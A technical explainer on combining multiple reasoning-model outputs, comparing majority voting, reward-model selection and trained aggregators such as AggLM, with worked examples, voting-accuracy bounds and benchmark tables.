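# Learned synthesis versus majority voting in reasoning models: how to tell genuine aggregation from shortcuts

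## Ways to turn several candidate solutions into one answer

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. Two runs on the same mathematics problem can therefore follow different lines of working and reach different answers. This also happens with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. If a model solves a problem on only half of its runs, the user needs a way to choose among the answers. Developers therefore often run the model several times and combine the results, which improves accuracy without changing the model but takes more computing.

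The simplest way to combine several solutions is to return the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, reasoning that correct solutions tend to agree on the final answer even when their methods differ, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. They sampled 40 solutions per problem from PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, accuracy rose to 74.4%, from 56.5% for a single solution built from the most likely token at each step.

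Counting throws away nearly everything the model wrote. The alternative is a second pass by a model that reads the attempts. A *candidate* is one complete attempt at the problem, which this second model sees together with others. An *aggregator* is a model that reads the problem and a set of candidates and writes one final answer. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, write the two steps as

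$$y_i \sim p_\theta(y \mid x), \quad i = 1, \dots, m, \qquad\qquad \tilde{y} \sim p_\phi(y \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_m),$$

where $x$ is the problem, the $y_i$ are the candidates and $\tilde{y}$ is the aggregator's output. Their prompt contains the problem and the attempts, with a warning that any, all or none of the attempts may be correct and an instruction to correct mistakes, fill gaps or combine useful ideas. The aggregator returns a whole new solution with its own working. Other designs want less back. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, let the aggregator reason about the candidates but take from it only the index number of the best one. The two models $p_\theta$ and $p_\phi$ can be one model under two prompts, or differ greatly in size: Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*,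 trained aggregators of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters to read the attempts of models with 7 to 32 billion.

### Four candidates and the basic measures

Take a small problem. A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pens and hands out 15 pens. How many pens are left? The answer is 69. Suppose that four runs of a model produce these candidates:

| Candidate | Working | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 × 12 = 84. Then 84 − 15 = 69. | 69 |
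| B | 7 × 10 = 70 and 7 × 2 = 14, so 84 pens. Then 84 − 15 = 69. | 69 |
| C | 7 × 12 = 84. For 84 − 15, take 8 − 1 = 7 and 5 − 4 = 1, so 71. | 71 |
| D | 7 × 12 = 74. Take away 10, then 5: first 64, then 59. | 59 |

*Majority voting* returns the most frequent final answer, $\arg\max_a \sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$. Here that is 69, which has two votes, while 71 and 59 have one each. Two out of four is a plurality rather than a majority, but the literature uses "majority voting", "plurality voting" and "self-consistency" for the same rule. The rule works only when a program can tell whether two answers match, so it suits tasks with discrete answers, such as numbers or named entities, as *KARL* (2026) notes.

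*Best-of-N with a reward model* uses a separate model, trained to score solutions, to rate each of the N candidates on its own, and outputs the one with the highest score. If candidates A to D score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, the output is A. If the reward model overrates C at 0.95, the output is C's answer, 71, regardless of the vote. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes an early version that samples 100 solutions per problem and uses a verifier to estimate the probability that each is correct. Weighted majority voting, a hybrid, adds up the scores of the candidates behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. With the first set of scores, 69 gets 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 from A and B.

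*Pass@1* is the average accuracy of a single attempt. On the pen problem two attempts in four succeed, so the estimate is 50%. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, an evaluator draws $n \ge k$ attempts, counts the $c$ correct ones and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

then averages over problems. The estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model. With $n = 4$, $c = 2$ and $k = 2$ it gives 5/6: of the six possible pairs of candidates, only C with D lacks a correct answer. The more obvious calculation, $1 - (1 - 0.5)^2$, gives 3/4. That is too low, because it allows the same attempt to come up twice in a pair. The estimator in turn assumes that the $n$ attempts are independent draws from the model, a condition that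 *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out.

These quantities differ substantially on real problems. Zhao and colleagues measured them for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Pass@1 was 50.9%, voting over eight candidates reached 67.9%, and pass@8 was 76.5%. The 8.6-point gap between the last two figures roughly represents cases in which a correct answer was among the candidates but voting did not select it, and these cases are the first target for anyone building an aggregator.

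The usual way to train an aggregator is *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. A program checks only the model's final answer, not its working, and gives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise. Training then makes rewarded outputs more likely. For the pen problem, an aggregator that answers 69 gets a reward of 1, and one that answers 71 gets 0. Qi and colleagues also give 0.05 for a wrong answer in the right format.

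### Five routes to 69

An aggregator that reads candidates A to D and prints 69 may have got there in any of five ways.

It may have voted. The last column of the table is enough for that, and the aggregator can ignore the working entirely.

It may have picked a candidate at random, which succeeds half the time on this set. A selector that cannot tell the candidates apart is also, in effect, choosing at random. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which four candidates have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and a judge gives all four the same top score. Choosing among them at random yields an expected quality of about 0.74, whereas a perfect judge would have picked the one at 0.90.

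The aggregator may have selected an answer by checking each solution's reasoning line by line. In that case, it finds that C subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in the units column and that D multiplied wrongly. It finds no error in A, so it returns A's answer.

Synthesis would instead combine correct parts of C and D, even though both have wrong final answers. The aggregator would take the correct product from C and the subtraction method from D, which is sound although D applied it to the wrong number. Subtracting 10 from 84 leaves 74, and subtracting 5 more leaves 69.

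Or the aggregator may have multiplied 7 by 12 and subtracted 15 itself, ignoring the candidates in its prompt. This is equivalent to a *fresh solve*, which is a new attempt by the same model without any candidates in view.

Voting, random choice and blind copying are *shortcuts*, meaning they earn reward without judging the candidates' reasoning. On this candidate set, neither the final answer nor the RLVR reward can show whether the model used one, since every route that ends at 69 earns a reward of 1. Farmanfarmaian (2026) makes the same point in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, using three ways to solve 6 × 7: "Accuracy alone cannot tell these possibilities apart."

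Changing the candidate set distinguishes some of the routes. If B repeats C's slip, 71 has two votes and 69 has one, so voting returns 71, while an aggregator that checks the working can still return 69. Removing A and B instead leaves only C's wrong answer, so voting, random choice and selection all fail, and an answer of 69 must come from synthesis or a fresh solve. On a problem this easy, no choice of candidates can distinguish synthesis from a fresh solve, because a model that can repair C's subtraction can presumably do the whole sum. Farmanfarmaian's experiment tests this directly by giving the same model the problem without any candidates.

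The aggregator's working is weaker evidence of synthesis than one might hope. Zhao and colleagues print an abridged example in which all eight candidates were wrong and their trained aggregator, AggLM, reached the correct answer, 510. They present this as synthesis of useful strategies from the candidates. In the published part of the working, the aggregator reaches 510, notes that the earlier solutions gave 15, 28 and 508, reconsiders, and keeps 510. This fits synthesis about as well as it fits solving the problem from scratch and then comparing answers.

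The routes can also be combined, and some combinations are sensible. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRAL*, want an aggregator to start again when no candidate is promising, so they treat a fresh solve as a skill in those cases. They also write majority voting as a special case of the aggregator $p_\phi$, which puts all its probability on candidates with the most common answer. Training can therefore lead an aggregator to vote, and voting earns a high reward wherever the majority is usually right.

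### From counting to trained aggregators

The 2022 voting method used only final answers. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) drew a distinction that is still used to organise the subject, between selection-based methods, which return one of the candidates and so can do no better than the best of them, and generation-based methods, which write a new output. Its system did both, on general instructions rather than mathematics. It compared the replies of 11 open models in pairs, ranked them, and passed the top three to a 3-billion-parameter model that combined them into a new reply.

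Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, returned to selection. They put all the responses in one prompt and asked the model to pick the most consistent, mainly to extend voting to tasks such as summarisation, where no program can match answers. On mathematics, the method scored almost the same as majority voting. With eight responses from Google's PaLM 2-L, it reached 90.2% on GSM8K, against 90.4% for majority voting, and 37.4% against 37.9% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Choosing a response at random scored 82.9% and 28.0%. Although the prompt asked for consistency, the result is a useful warning that a model can see every line of working and still only approximate a vote count.

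Later work trained models to synthesize answers. In *CoT-based Synthesizer*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that generates training examples of synthesis, partly to help with sets in which every candidate is flawed. In the same year, Qi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer. Qi and colleagues tell the aggregator to identify one correct answer among the candidates, whereas Zhao and colleagues, in their prompt for AggLM, invite it to repair and combine them.

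More recent systems train candidate generation along with aggregation. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes ParaGator, which trains candidate generation to maximise pass@k, which favours varied attempts, and aggregation to maximise pass@1. Hamid and colleagues reward each candidate by the aggregator's average performance on the sets that contained it, so a candidate with a wrong answer can earn credit for a useful idea.

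### Two readings of "genuine aggregation"

Claims that a model "genuinely" aggregates can mean two things. In the weaker sense, the aggregator must judge the candidates' reasoning and act on that judgement, for example by choosing the one correct answer out of four when the other three agree on a wrong one. In the stronger sense, the aggregator must synthesize, which means reaching a correct answer by using or repairing steps from the candidates. Selecting a finished solution, however carefully, does not meet the stronger definition.

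Zhao and colleagues want AggLM to adopt a correct candidate when the set has one, and otherwise to build a correct solution that "did not appear verbatim in the set". Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Refine*, put more emphasis on building new solutions. Their method, Generative Self-Refinement (GSR), trains a small model on a larger model's refinements. They keep training examples in which all the candidates are wrong, so that the small model learns to do more than select. Khairi, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Making, Not Taking, the Best of N*, object to selection because choosing one candidate discards whatever was useful in the rest.

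Toshniwal and colleagues chose selection over synthesis, citing the good results of earlier selectors and a finding by Qi and colleagues that supposedly synthesised outputs are often copies of an input. They also chose it because a trainer can check all the candidates once, in advance, and then know the reward for every possible choice, while each newly written solution needs its own check.

Evidence that a system does better than majority voting is easily mistaken for evidence that it synthesizes the candidate solutions. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) examines whether a system performs "genuine reasoning-based synthesis" and reports, as part of its answer, that the system beats majority voting on eight of nine datasets. This is good evidence that the system does more than count votes, but a competent selector would also beat the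 vote, and a strong model that solved each task again might too. The paper's case studies, in which outputs draw on intermediate evidence from several parallel agents, are more direct evidence of synthesis, but they don't show how often it happens.

The following sections treat the two readings separately. Selection, the weaker kind, may be enough for someone who only wants more right answers. But an aggregator that only selects can never score above pass@k on the same k candidates, because it has no correct answer to return when all of them are wrong.

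## What voting, random choice and perfect selection would score

An evaluator who knows how often the model is right and how its mistakes are distributed can calculate in advance what voting and random choice would score, as well as this selection ceiling, pass@k. An aggregator's measured accuracy means little without these scores to compare it with.

### Voting with many candidates

Suppose a model attempts one problem again and again. Each possible answer has a probability, which is the total probability of all the lines of working that end in it. As candidates accumulate, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability, so the most probable answer wins. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved this for language models. On a test set of $D$ problems, voting accuracy tends to

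$$\lim_{N\to\infty} \text{acc}_N = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}\Big[y_i = \arg\max_y \pi(y\mid x_i)\Big],$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates, $x_i$ is a problem, $y_i$ is its correct answer and $\pi(y \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model's attempt ends in answer $y$. The bracket counts 1 if the correct answer is also the most probable one, and 0 otherwise. The limit is therefore the share of problems on which the model's favourite answer is right.

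Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, give bounds on how quickly a single problem approaches its limit. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the correct answer and $p_2, \dots, p_J$ the probabilities of the wrong ones. If $p_1$ is the largest, then

$$\Pr(\text{vote is correct}) \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_{j=2}^{J} e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_j})^2}.$$

If some wrong answer $j$ is more probable than the correct one, then

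$$\Pr(\text{vote is correct}) \;\le\; e^{-N(\sqrt{p_j}-\sqrt{p_1})^2}.$$

Each term of the sum is an upper bound on the probability that wrong answer $j$ gets at least as many votes as the correct answer. The exponent grows in proportion to $N$, at a rate set by the squared difference between the square roots of the two answers' probabilities, so voting needs many candidates to reliably beat a wrong answer that is nearly as likely as the correct one. A simpler bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) replaces every term with $e^{-N\gamma^2/2}$, where $\gamma$ is the gap in probability between the top two answers.

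If a model solves a problem on 40% of its attempts, pass@1 is 40% however the wrong answers are distributed, but the accuracy of voting depends on that distribution. If the wrong attempts fall evenly on 60 different answers, each has probability 0.01, and the lower bound guarantees that a vote over 40 candidates is right more than 99.9% of the time. If the wrong attempts all give the same answer, that answer has probability 0.6, and a vote over 100 candidates is right at most 13% of the time.

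Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call voting a "mode amplifier", the mode being the most probable answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting over 64 samples instead of taking one lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger. A small average gain can therefore hide losses on most of the questions. These are small models without reasoning training, and Llama started close to the 25% that guessing would score, so the rates may not carry over to stronger models.

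### Accuracy by the number of correct candidates

With only four candidates the bounds are too loose to use. When the wrong attempts all agree, for instance, the upper bound is 92% and the true figure is 35%. An exact calculation is easy, however. Let $c$ be the number of correct candidates in a set of four. Any aggregator's accuracy is then

$$A = \sum_{c=0}^{4} P(c)\,A(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of sets with exactly $c$ correct candidates and $A(c)$ is the aggregator's accuracy on those sets. The aggregator has no influence over $P(c)$, which depends on the problems and on the model that wrote the candidates. An evaluator can change it by choosing the sets. Farmanfarmaian built candidate sets to order, and 220 of the 472 in the main evaluation are all-wrong. A total over such a collection isn't comparable with a total over ordinary samples, which is a good reason to report $A(c)$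 separately for each $c$.

For random choice, $A(c) = c/4$. For perfect selection, $A(c) = 0$ when $c = 0$ and $A(c) = 1$ when $c \geq 1$.

The curve for voting depends on whether the wrong answers agree. With three or four correct candidates out of four, the correct answer always wins. With two, it wins if the two wrong answers differ and ties if they agree. With one, it loses if any two of the three wrong answers agree. If all three differ, every answer has one vote, and a random tie-break picks the correct one a quarter of the time.

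Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, proved that these two arrangements, with all wrong answers the same or all different, are the extremes for any number of votes. Their argument is that splitting a group of identical wrong votes into smaller groups can never hurt the correct answer. With $k$ votes, of which $R$ are correct, expected voting accuracy lies between

$$\Pr(R > k/2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(R = k/2) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(R \ge 2) + \tfrac{1}{k}\Pr(R = 1).$$

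With the same number of correct responses, a vote's accuracy can vary widely depending on how much the wrong responses agree. Gui and colleagues give the example of 20 stored responses, eight of them correct, from which an evaluator draws nine at random and takes a vote. If the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, the vote is right 20.5% of the time, and if they all give different answers, it is right 97.8% of the time.

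An evaluator who records only whether each candidate is right or wrong therefore can't calculate the voting baseline later. For four model configurations on SuperGPQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark, such records left voting accuracy uncertain by 16 to 33 percentage points. Some of that uncertainty comes from attempts that contain no usable answer, perhaps because the model ran out of tokens. These attempts don't count as votes, so a single correct candidate wins if the other three have no usable answer, and the voting values given above no longer apply.

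### A worked example

Suppose each of four candidates is correct with probability 0.4, independently of the others. Then the probability that exactly $c$ are correct is $P(c) = \binom{4}{c}\,0.4^c\,0.6^{4-c}$, and each route's total is the sum of the entries in its row, each weighted by the share at the top of its column.

| | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
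| Share of sets, P(c) | 0.1296 | 0.3456 | 0.3456 | 0.1536 | 0.0256 | 1 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Voting, wrong answers all agree | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Voting, wrong answers all differ | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Perfect selection | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Fresh solve, same model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

When the wrong answers all agree, voting does worse than picking a candidate at random. It scores 0.35 with either three or four candidates, so the fourth does not improve accuracy. Liu (2026) proved in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that with two possible answers and random tie-breaks, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as one vote fewer.

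Perfect selection beats the better of the two voting scores by 26 points, all of them from sets with one correct candidate. A much weaker selector, which finds the lone correct candidate half the time and otherwise votes, would still score 0.70, nine points above voting. All-wrong sets make up only 13% of the total, so an aggregator that solved every one of them and voted on the rest would gain 13 points. An aggregator can therefore beat voting by a wide margin without producing a new answer, and in this example most of the available improvement comes from better selection.

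The shape of the curve is more informative than the total, but the curve has to be read as a whole. A rule that always returned the odd one out would find a lone correct answer among three identical mistakes, which would look like excellent judgement at $c = 1$. But it would fail whenever three candidates were right and one was wrong.

### Breaking ties

At $c = 1$ with three different wrong answers, the votes contain no information about which answer is correct, so the score depends on how the evaluator handles the tie. A random tie-break gives the 0.61 in the table. Counting every tie as a failure lowers it to 0.52. Counting a tie as a success whenever the correct answer is among the tied answers raises it to 0.87, the same as perfect selection, even though the votes don't identify the correct answer.

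The way ties are scored affects the refinement gap, which is the aggregator's accuracy minus that of voting on the same candidates. If the voting baseline counts ties as wrong, an aggregator that merely votes and guesses between tied answers would show a gap of nearly nine points. Returning the first of the tied answers is a fair alternative to a random draw, provided that the candidates are in random order. Tie-breaking matters less with more votes. Bahuguna, who broke ties alphabetically, found that switching to random tie-breaks changed the results only in the third decimal place.

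### Errors that candidates share

In practice, some wrong answers to a problem agree and others differ. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match, using Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters with reasoning switched off and on. On AIME problems, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the chance was 0.10 to 0.14 with reasoning off and 0.19 to 0.26 with it on. On GPQA Diamond, which has only three wrong options per question, the chance was 0.61 to 0.65 with reasoning off and 0.74 to 0.77 with it on. Reasoning raised the chance of a match in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks.

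If $s$ is this chance, voting accuracy at $c = 2$ is $1 - s/2$. In the worked example, voting would total a little over 0.5 with the highest AIME figure and about 0.4 with the highest GPQA figure. The same selector would show a larger gain over voting on multiple-choice questions than on AIME only because voting does worse on multiple-choice questions.

Wrong answers may agree because the model tends to make the same mistake on that problem, or because the runs are dependent in some further way. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) tries to measure this distinction. The calculations here cover only the first cause, since they treat runs on a given problem as independent.

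Even then, candidates tend to succeed and fail together, because some problems are harder than others. Liu illustrates the extreme case with a model that always solves some problems and never solves the rest, so that voting gains nothing. Three sets of problems with the same pass@1 of 0.40 show how much this matters:

| Chance of solving each problem | Voting, wrong answers all agree | Voting, wrong answers all differ | Perfect selection | All-wrong sets |
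|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 on every problem | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 0.7 on half, 0.1 on half | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 1 on 40%, 0 on 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% |

As difficulty becomes more uneven across problems, sets of candidate answers are more often entirely wrong, which lowers the score that perfect selection can reach. Selection can then improve the score less, and there are more problems that only synthesis or a fresh attempt could solve.

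Uneven difficulty also changes the curve for a fresh solve. If $q$ is the model's chance of solving a given problem, a fresh solve's accuracy on sets with $c$ correct candidates is the average of $q$ over the problems that produced those sets:

$$A_{\text{fresh}}(c) = \mathbb{E}[q \mid c] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[q^{\,c+1}(1-q)^{4-c}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[q^{\,c}(1-q)^{4-c}\big]}.$$

When every problem has $q = 0.4$, the curve is flat. For the half-and-half mixture in the second row of the table, it rises from 0.11 at $c = 0$ to 0.22, 0.61, 0.69 and 0.70 at $c = 1$ to $4$. It rises even though the model never uses the candidates, because a set with three correct candidates almost certainly comes from one of the easier problems. A rising curve is therefore not evidence that an aggregator uses its candidates.

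A score above zero on all-wrong sets doesn't prove synthesis either, since the fresh solve gets 0.11 there. A total above the selection ceiling doesn't prove it, because an aggregator could select perfectly and start again whenever all four candidates were wrong. Starting again amounts to a fifth attempt, so its accuracy would be pass@5, which is 0.92 in the worked example and 0.70 in the mixture. To show whether the candidates contributed anything, the aggregator must be compared with the same model's fresh solves on the same problems.

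Li and Long's measurements on 500 problems from MATH suggest that real problems vary quite a lot in difficulty. They drew nine solutions per problem from gpt-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. The correct answer was among the nine but lost the vote on 6.6% of problems, and it never appeared on about 22%. A perfect selector would have scored about 78%, against roughly 71% for voting. This gap is much smaller than in the worked example. Qwen2.5-7B gave nearly the same figures. Li and Long capped each solution at 1,024 tokens, which probably cut some attempts short and inflated the share of problems with no correct answer.

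To close that gap, an aggregator needs some signal besides the vote count that helps identify the correct candidate. The model's own confidence is the easiest signal to try, but the evidence on it is mixed. In *Compare to Correct*, Hua, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at votes that went wrong although a correct candidate was present. In 70% to 92% of them, depending on the model and benchmark, candidates with the correct answer tended to have higher confidence than candidates with a wrong answer that had at least as many votes. But this leaves out the cases in which confidence would overturn a correct vote. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, across eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting. When weighting changed the answer, the new answer was right only 56.3% of the time. Hua and colleagues do report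 an average gain of about two points from a method that compares candidates in pairs. Confidence therefore probably helps a little, but an aggregator that reads the candidates' working has more information to use.

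## Benchmark comparisons of trained aggregators with majority voting

An aggregator that reads the candidates' reasoning should beat majority voting if it can tell which reasoning is sound. In September 2025, Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested this with AggLM, a trained aggregator with 1.7 billion parameters. Their results allow comparisons with majority voting, reward models, the aggregator's own untrained version and the selection ceiling.

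### How AggLM works

AggLM starts from Qwen3-1.7B. The Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before writing a shorter final solution, and a non-thinking mode, in which they answer directly. Zhao and colleagues took about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers from the DeepScaler collection. For each problem, they sampled 128 thinking-mode solutions from Qwen3-1.7B and divided them into 16 sets of eight. They then removed some of the sets in which the most common answer was correct, which left 446,220 training examples.

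The model is prompted to repair and combine the eight attempts. During training, it writes eight outputs for each prompt. Each output scores 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the training algorithm makes outputs that score above the average for their prompt more likely.

The aggregator's input is much shorter than the solver's full output. Qwen3-1.7B's solutions averaged more than 10,000 tokens on the test problems, while the training prompt, which included all eight candidates, was limited to 16,384 tokens. The candidates therefore contain only the write-up that follows the thinking. Zhao and colleagues motivate their method partly by the correct steps in thought traces that go wrong elsewhere, but AggLM's input excludes any step that the write-up leaves out.

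The four test sets are the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American contests, AIME and the harder Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), with 30 problems each. For every problem, Zhao and colleagues drew 128 new solutions, divided them into 16 sets of eight, and had the aggregator write four answers per set. Averaging over these 64 answers removes most of the random variation from sampling, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems, each worth 3.3 points.

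These are the scores, in percent, for candidates that Qwen3-1.7B wrote in thinking mode:

| | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT24 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Majority voting | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Best-of-8, 7B reward model | 59.4 | 40.3 | 28.1 | 22.5 |
| Best-of-8, 72B reward model | 56.6 | 40.4 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
| Weighted voting, 72B reward model | 62.3 | 38.5 | 27.6 | 18.0 |
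| Untrained Qwen3-1.7B, same prompt | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| AggLM | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| Selection ceiling (pass@8) | 76.5 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

AggLM beats majority voting by 2.8 to 5.4 percentage points on the four contests. Over all 120 problems, that is about five more problems solved, which would be weak evidence by itself. But AggLM also beat voting on all four contests with each of two other sources of candidates. Twelve wins in twelve comparisons are harder to attribute to chance, even though the comparisons reuse the same problems.

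The untrained model scored below majority voting on both AIME benchmarks and slightly above it on both HMMT benchmarks, so the prompt alone isn't enough to beat voting consistently. The reward models are weak baselines. On HMMT25, weighting the votes by the larger reward model's scores gave 18.0%, worse than a single attempt, so AggLM's lead over these models is weak evidence that it aggregates well.

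AggLM writes 3,000 to 3,800 tokens per answer, about a third of what a new solution takes, so comparing it with majority voting over eight candidates is close to fair in output tokens. AggLM with eight candidates also beat voting with 16 on three of the four contests.

AggLM gained most over majority voting on sets where even the most common answer had few votes, and matched it where most candidates agreed. Ties are also most common in those low-vote sets, and an aggregator that is only slightly good at picking the correct answer can beat a random choice among tied answers.

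### How much of the gain selection could explain

All four AggLM scores in the table are below pass@8. If AggLM had only selected from the candidate answers, it would have needed to return the correct answer in 92%, 81%, 91% and 72% of the sets that contained one, in the table's order of contests, to get its scores. Majority voting returns it in 89%, 75%, 79% and 60% of those sets. A model could plausibly achieve this improvement by only reading the candidates and selecting one.

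A score below the ceiling doesn't prove that AggLM only selects, because it sometimes produces an answer that no candidate gave, as it did with 510. But it could have reached these totals without doing so often, and selection could account for every gain over voting.

With candidates that Qwen3-1.7B wrote in non-thinking mode, one score does pass the ceiling:

| | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT24 | HMMT25 |
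|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 18.1 | 15.4 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Untrained Qwen3-1.7B, same prompt | 28.5 | 17.8 | 16.3 | 12.1 |
| AggLM | 30.0 | 19.8 | 17.0 | 12.8 |
| Selection ceiling (pass@8) | 32.8 | 24.5 | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B alone in thinking mode (pass@1) | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |

AggLM scores 17.0% on HMMT24, above the ceiling of 16.1%. The excess is less than a third of one problem, and Zhao and colleagues estimated the ceiling from a different sampling of candidate sets, so some of the excess may be noise. The untrained model also exceeds the ceiling, so training didn't create the excess.

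The last row of the table suggests a simpler explanation than synthesis, which is that AggLM sometimes solves the problem from scratch. Its published outputs open with a block of thinking, so the aggregator ran in thinking mode, while the candidates came from a mode in which the same model is far weaker. In thinking mode and without candidates, Qwen3-1.7B solves 22.5% of HMMT24, so occasional fresh solves would be enough to pass the ceiling. If AggLM found the correct answer in 80% of the sets that had one, it would need to solve only about 5% of the all-wrong sets to reach 17.0%.

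Discarding these candidates and letting the model think would have given better results. AggLM probably stays so far below the last row because its working is short. It seems to have learned to use about 3,000 tokens for checking and comparing, whereas a solver uses 10,000, and the untrained model is just as brief when given candidates.

### The refinement gap and model size

Wang and colleagues introduced the *refinement gap*, an aggregator's lead over majority voting on the same candidates, to isolate what the aggregator adds. They had models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, none trained to aggregate, combine four of their own candidates on AIME24 and AIME25. They tested both instruction-following models (Qwen2.5-Instruct) and reasoning models (distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ).

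Every model did better as an aggregator than on a single attempt. Compared with voting, the small models gained almost nothing or did worse. Wang and colleagues report that the gap between aggregation and voting becomes larger at around 14 billion parameters. They also found that the gap has little to do with how well a model solves the problems in a single attempt. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation solved 54.4% of AIME24 on a single attempt and had an average gap of −0.8 points. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved less than 20% and gained 3.1 points over voting on the same test.

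The evidence for a threshold at 14 billion parameters is weaker than the evidence for the general trend. Wang and colleagues tested three untrained Qwen2.5-Instruct models, and the gaps on AIME24 and AIME25 were −1.1 and +1.7 at 7 billion parameters, −1.5 and 0.0 at 14 billion, and +3.1 and +0.5 at 32 billion. The 14-billion model did worse than the 7-billion model on both benchmarks, though every gap is smaller than one problem out of 30. Aggarwal and colleagues also found that two newer Qwen3 models, each with only 4 billion parameters, beat voting on four mathematics benchmarks without any training in aggregation.

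The gap is also hard to compare across models because the room between voting and the selection ceiling varies. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves 7% of AIME25 on a single attempt, so most of its candidate sets contain no correct answer, and even an excellent judge would show a small gap. When nearly all candidates are correct, voting leaves little room for improvement. Dividing the gap by the available room would make the comparison fairer. By this measure, AggLM closes 57% of the distance between voting and the ceiling on HMMT24 and about 30% on the other three contests.

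Wang and colleagues trained GSR on a larger model's refinements, which raised its average lead over majority voting across five benchmarks from zero to 3.1 points. The lead was 6.0 points on AIME24 and 5.0 on AIME25. Because aggregation requires an extra model call, they also tested voting with a fifth candidate. This raised voting's average only from 70.5% to 71.1%, compared with 73.6% for GSR.

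With two candidates on AIME24, GSR slightly exceeded the selection ceiling, scoring 63.2% against 62.5%. An obvious alternative explanation is again that the model solved some problems from scratch. It is prompted to generate a correct solution itself if all the candidates are wrong, and GSR solves half of AIME24 on its own.

### Models that only select

If selection can explain gains like AggLM's, a system that can only select should be able to match them. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) built such a system by prompting a model, without training it. The model reads summaries of the candidates, groups them by final answer, looks for errors, and outputs the index of the best one. When there are too many candidates for one prompt, the system runs a knockout tournament. Choosing among 64 candidates takes five comparisons if the model reads up to 16 at a time, and 63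 if it reads two at a time.

The GenSelect evaluation used 256 problems from AIME and HMMT, with 64 candidates per problem from QwQ-32B, which also did the selecting. Majority voting scored 68.4%, and GenSelect scored 72.1%. Repeating the selection eight times and voting on the results gave 73.4%. Scoring each candidate separately with the same model gave only 69.1%, so comparing solutions side by side seems to help. A perfect selector would have scored 85.2%.

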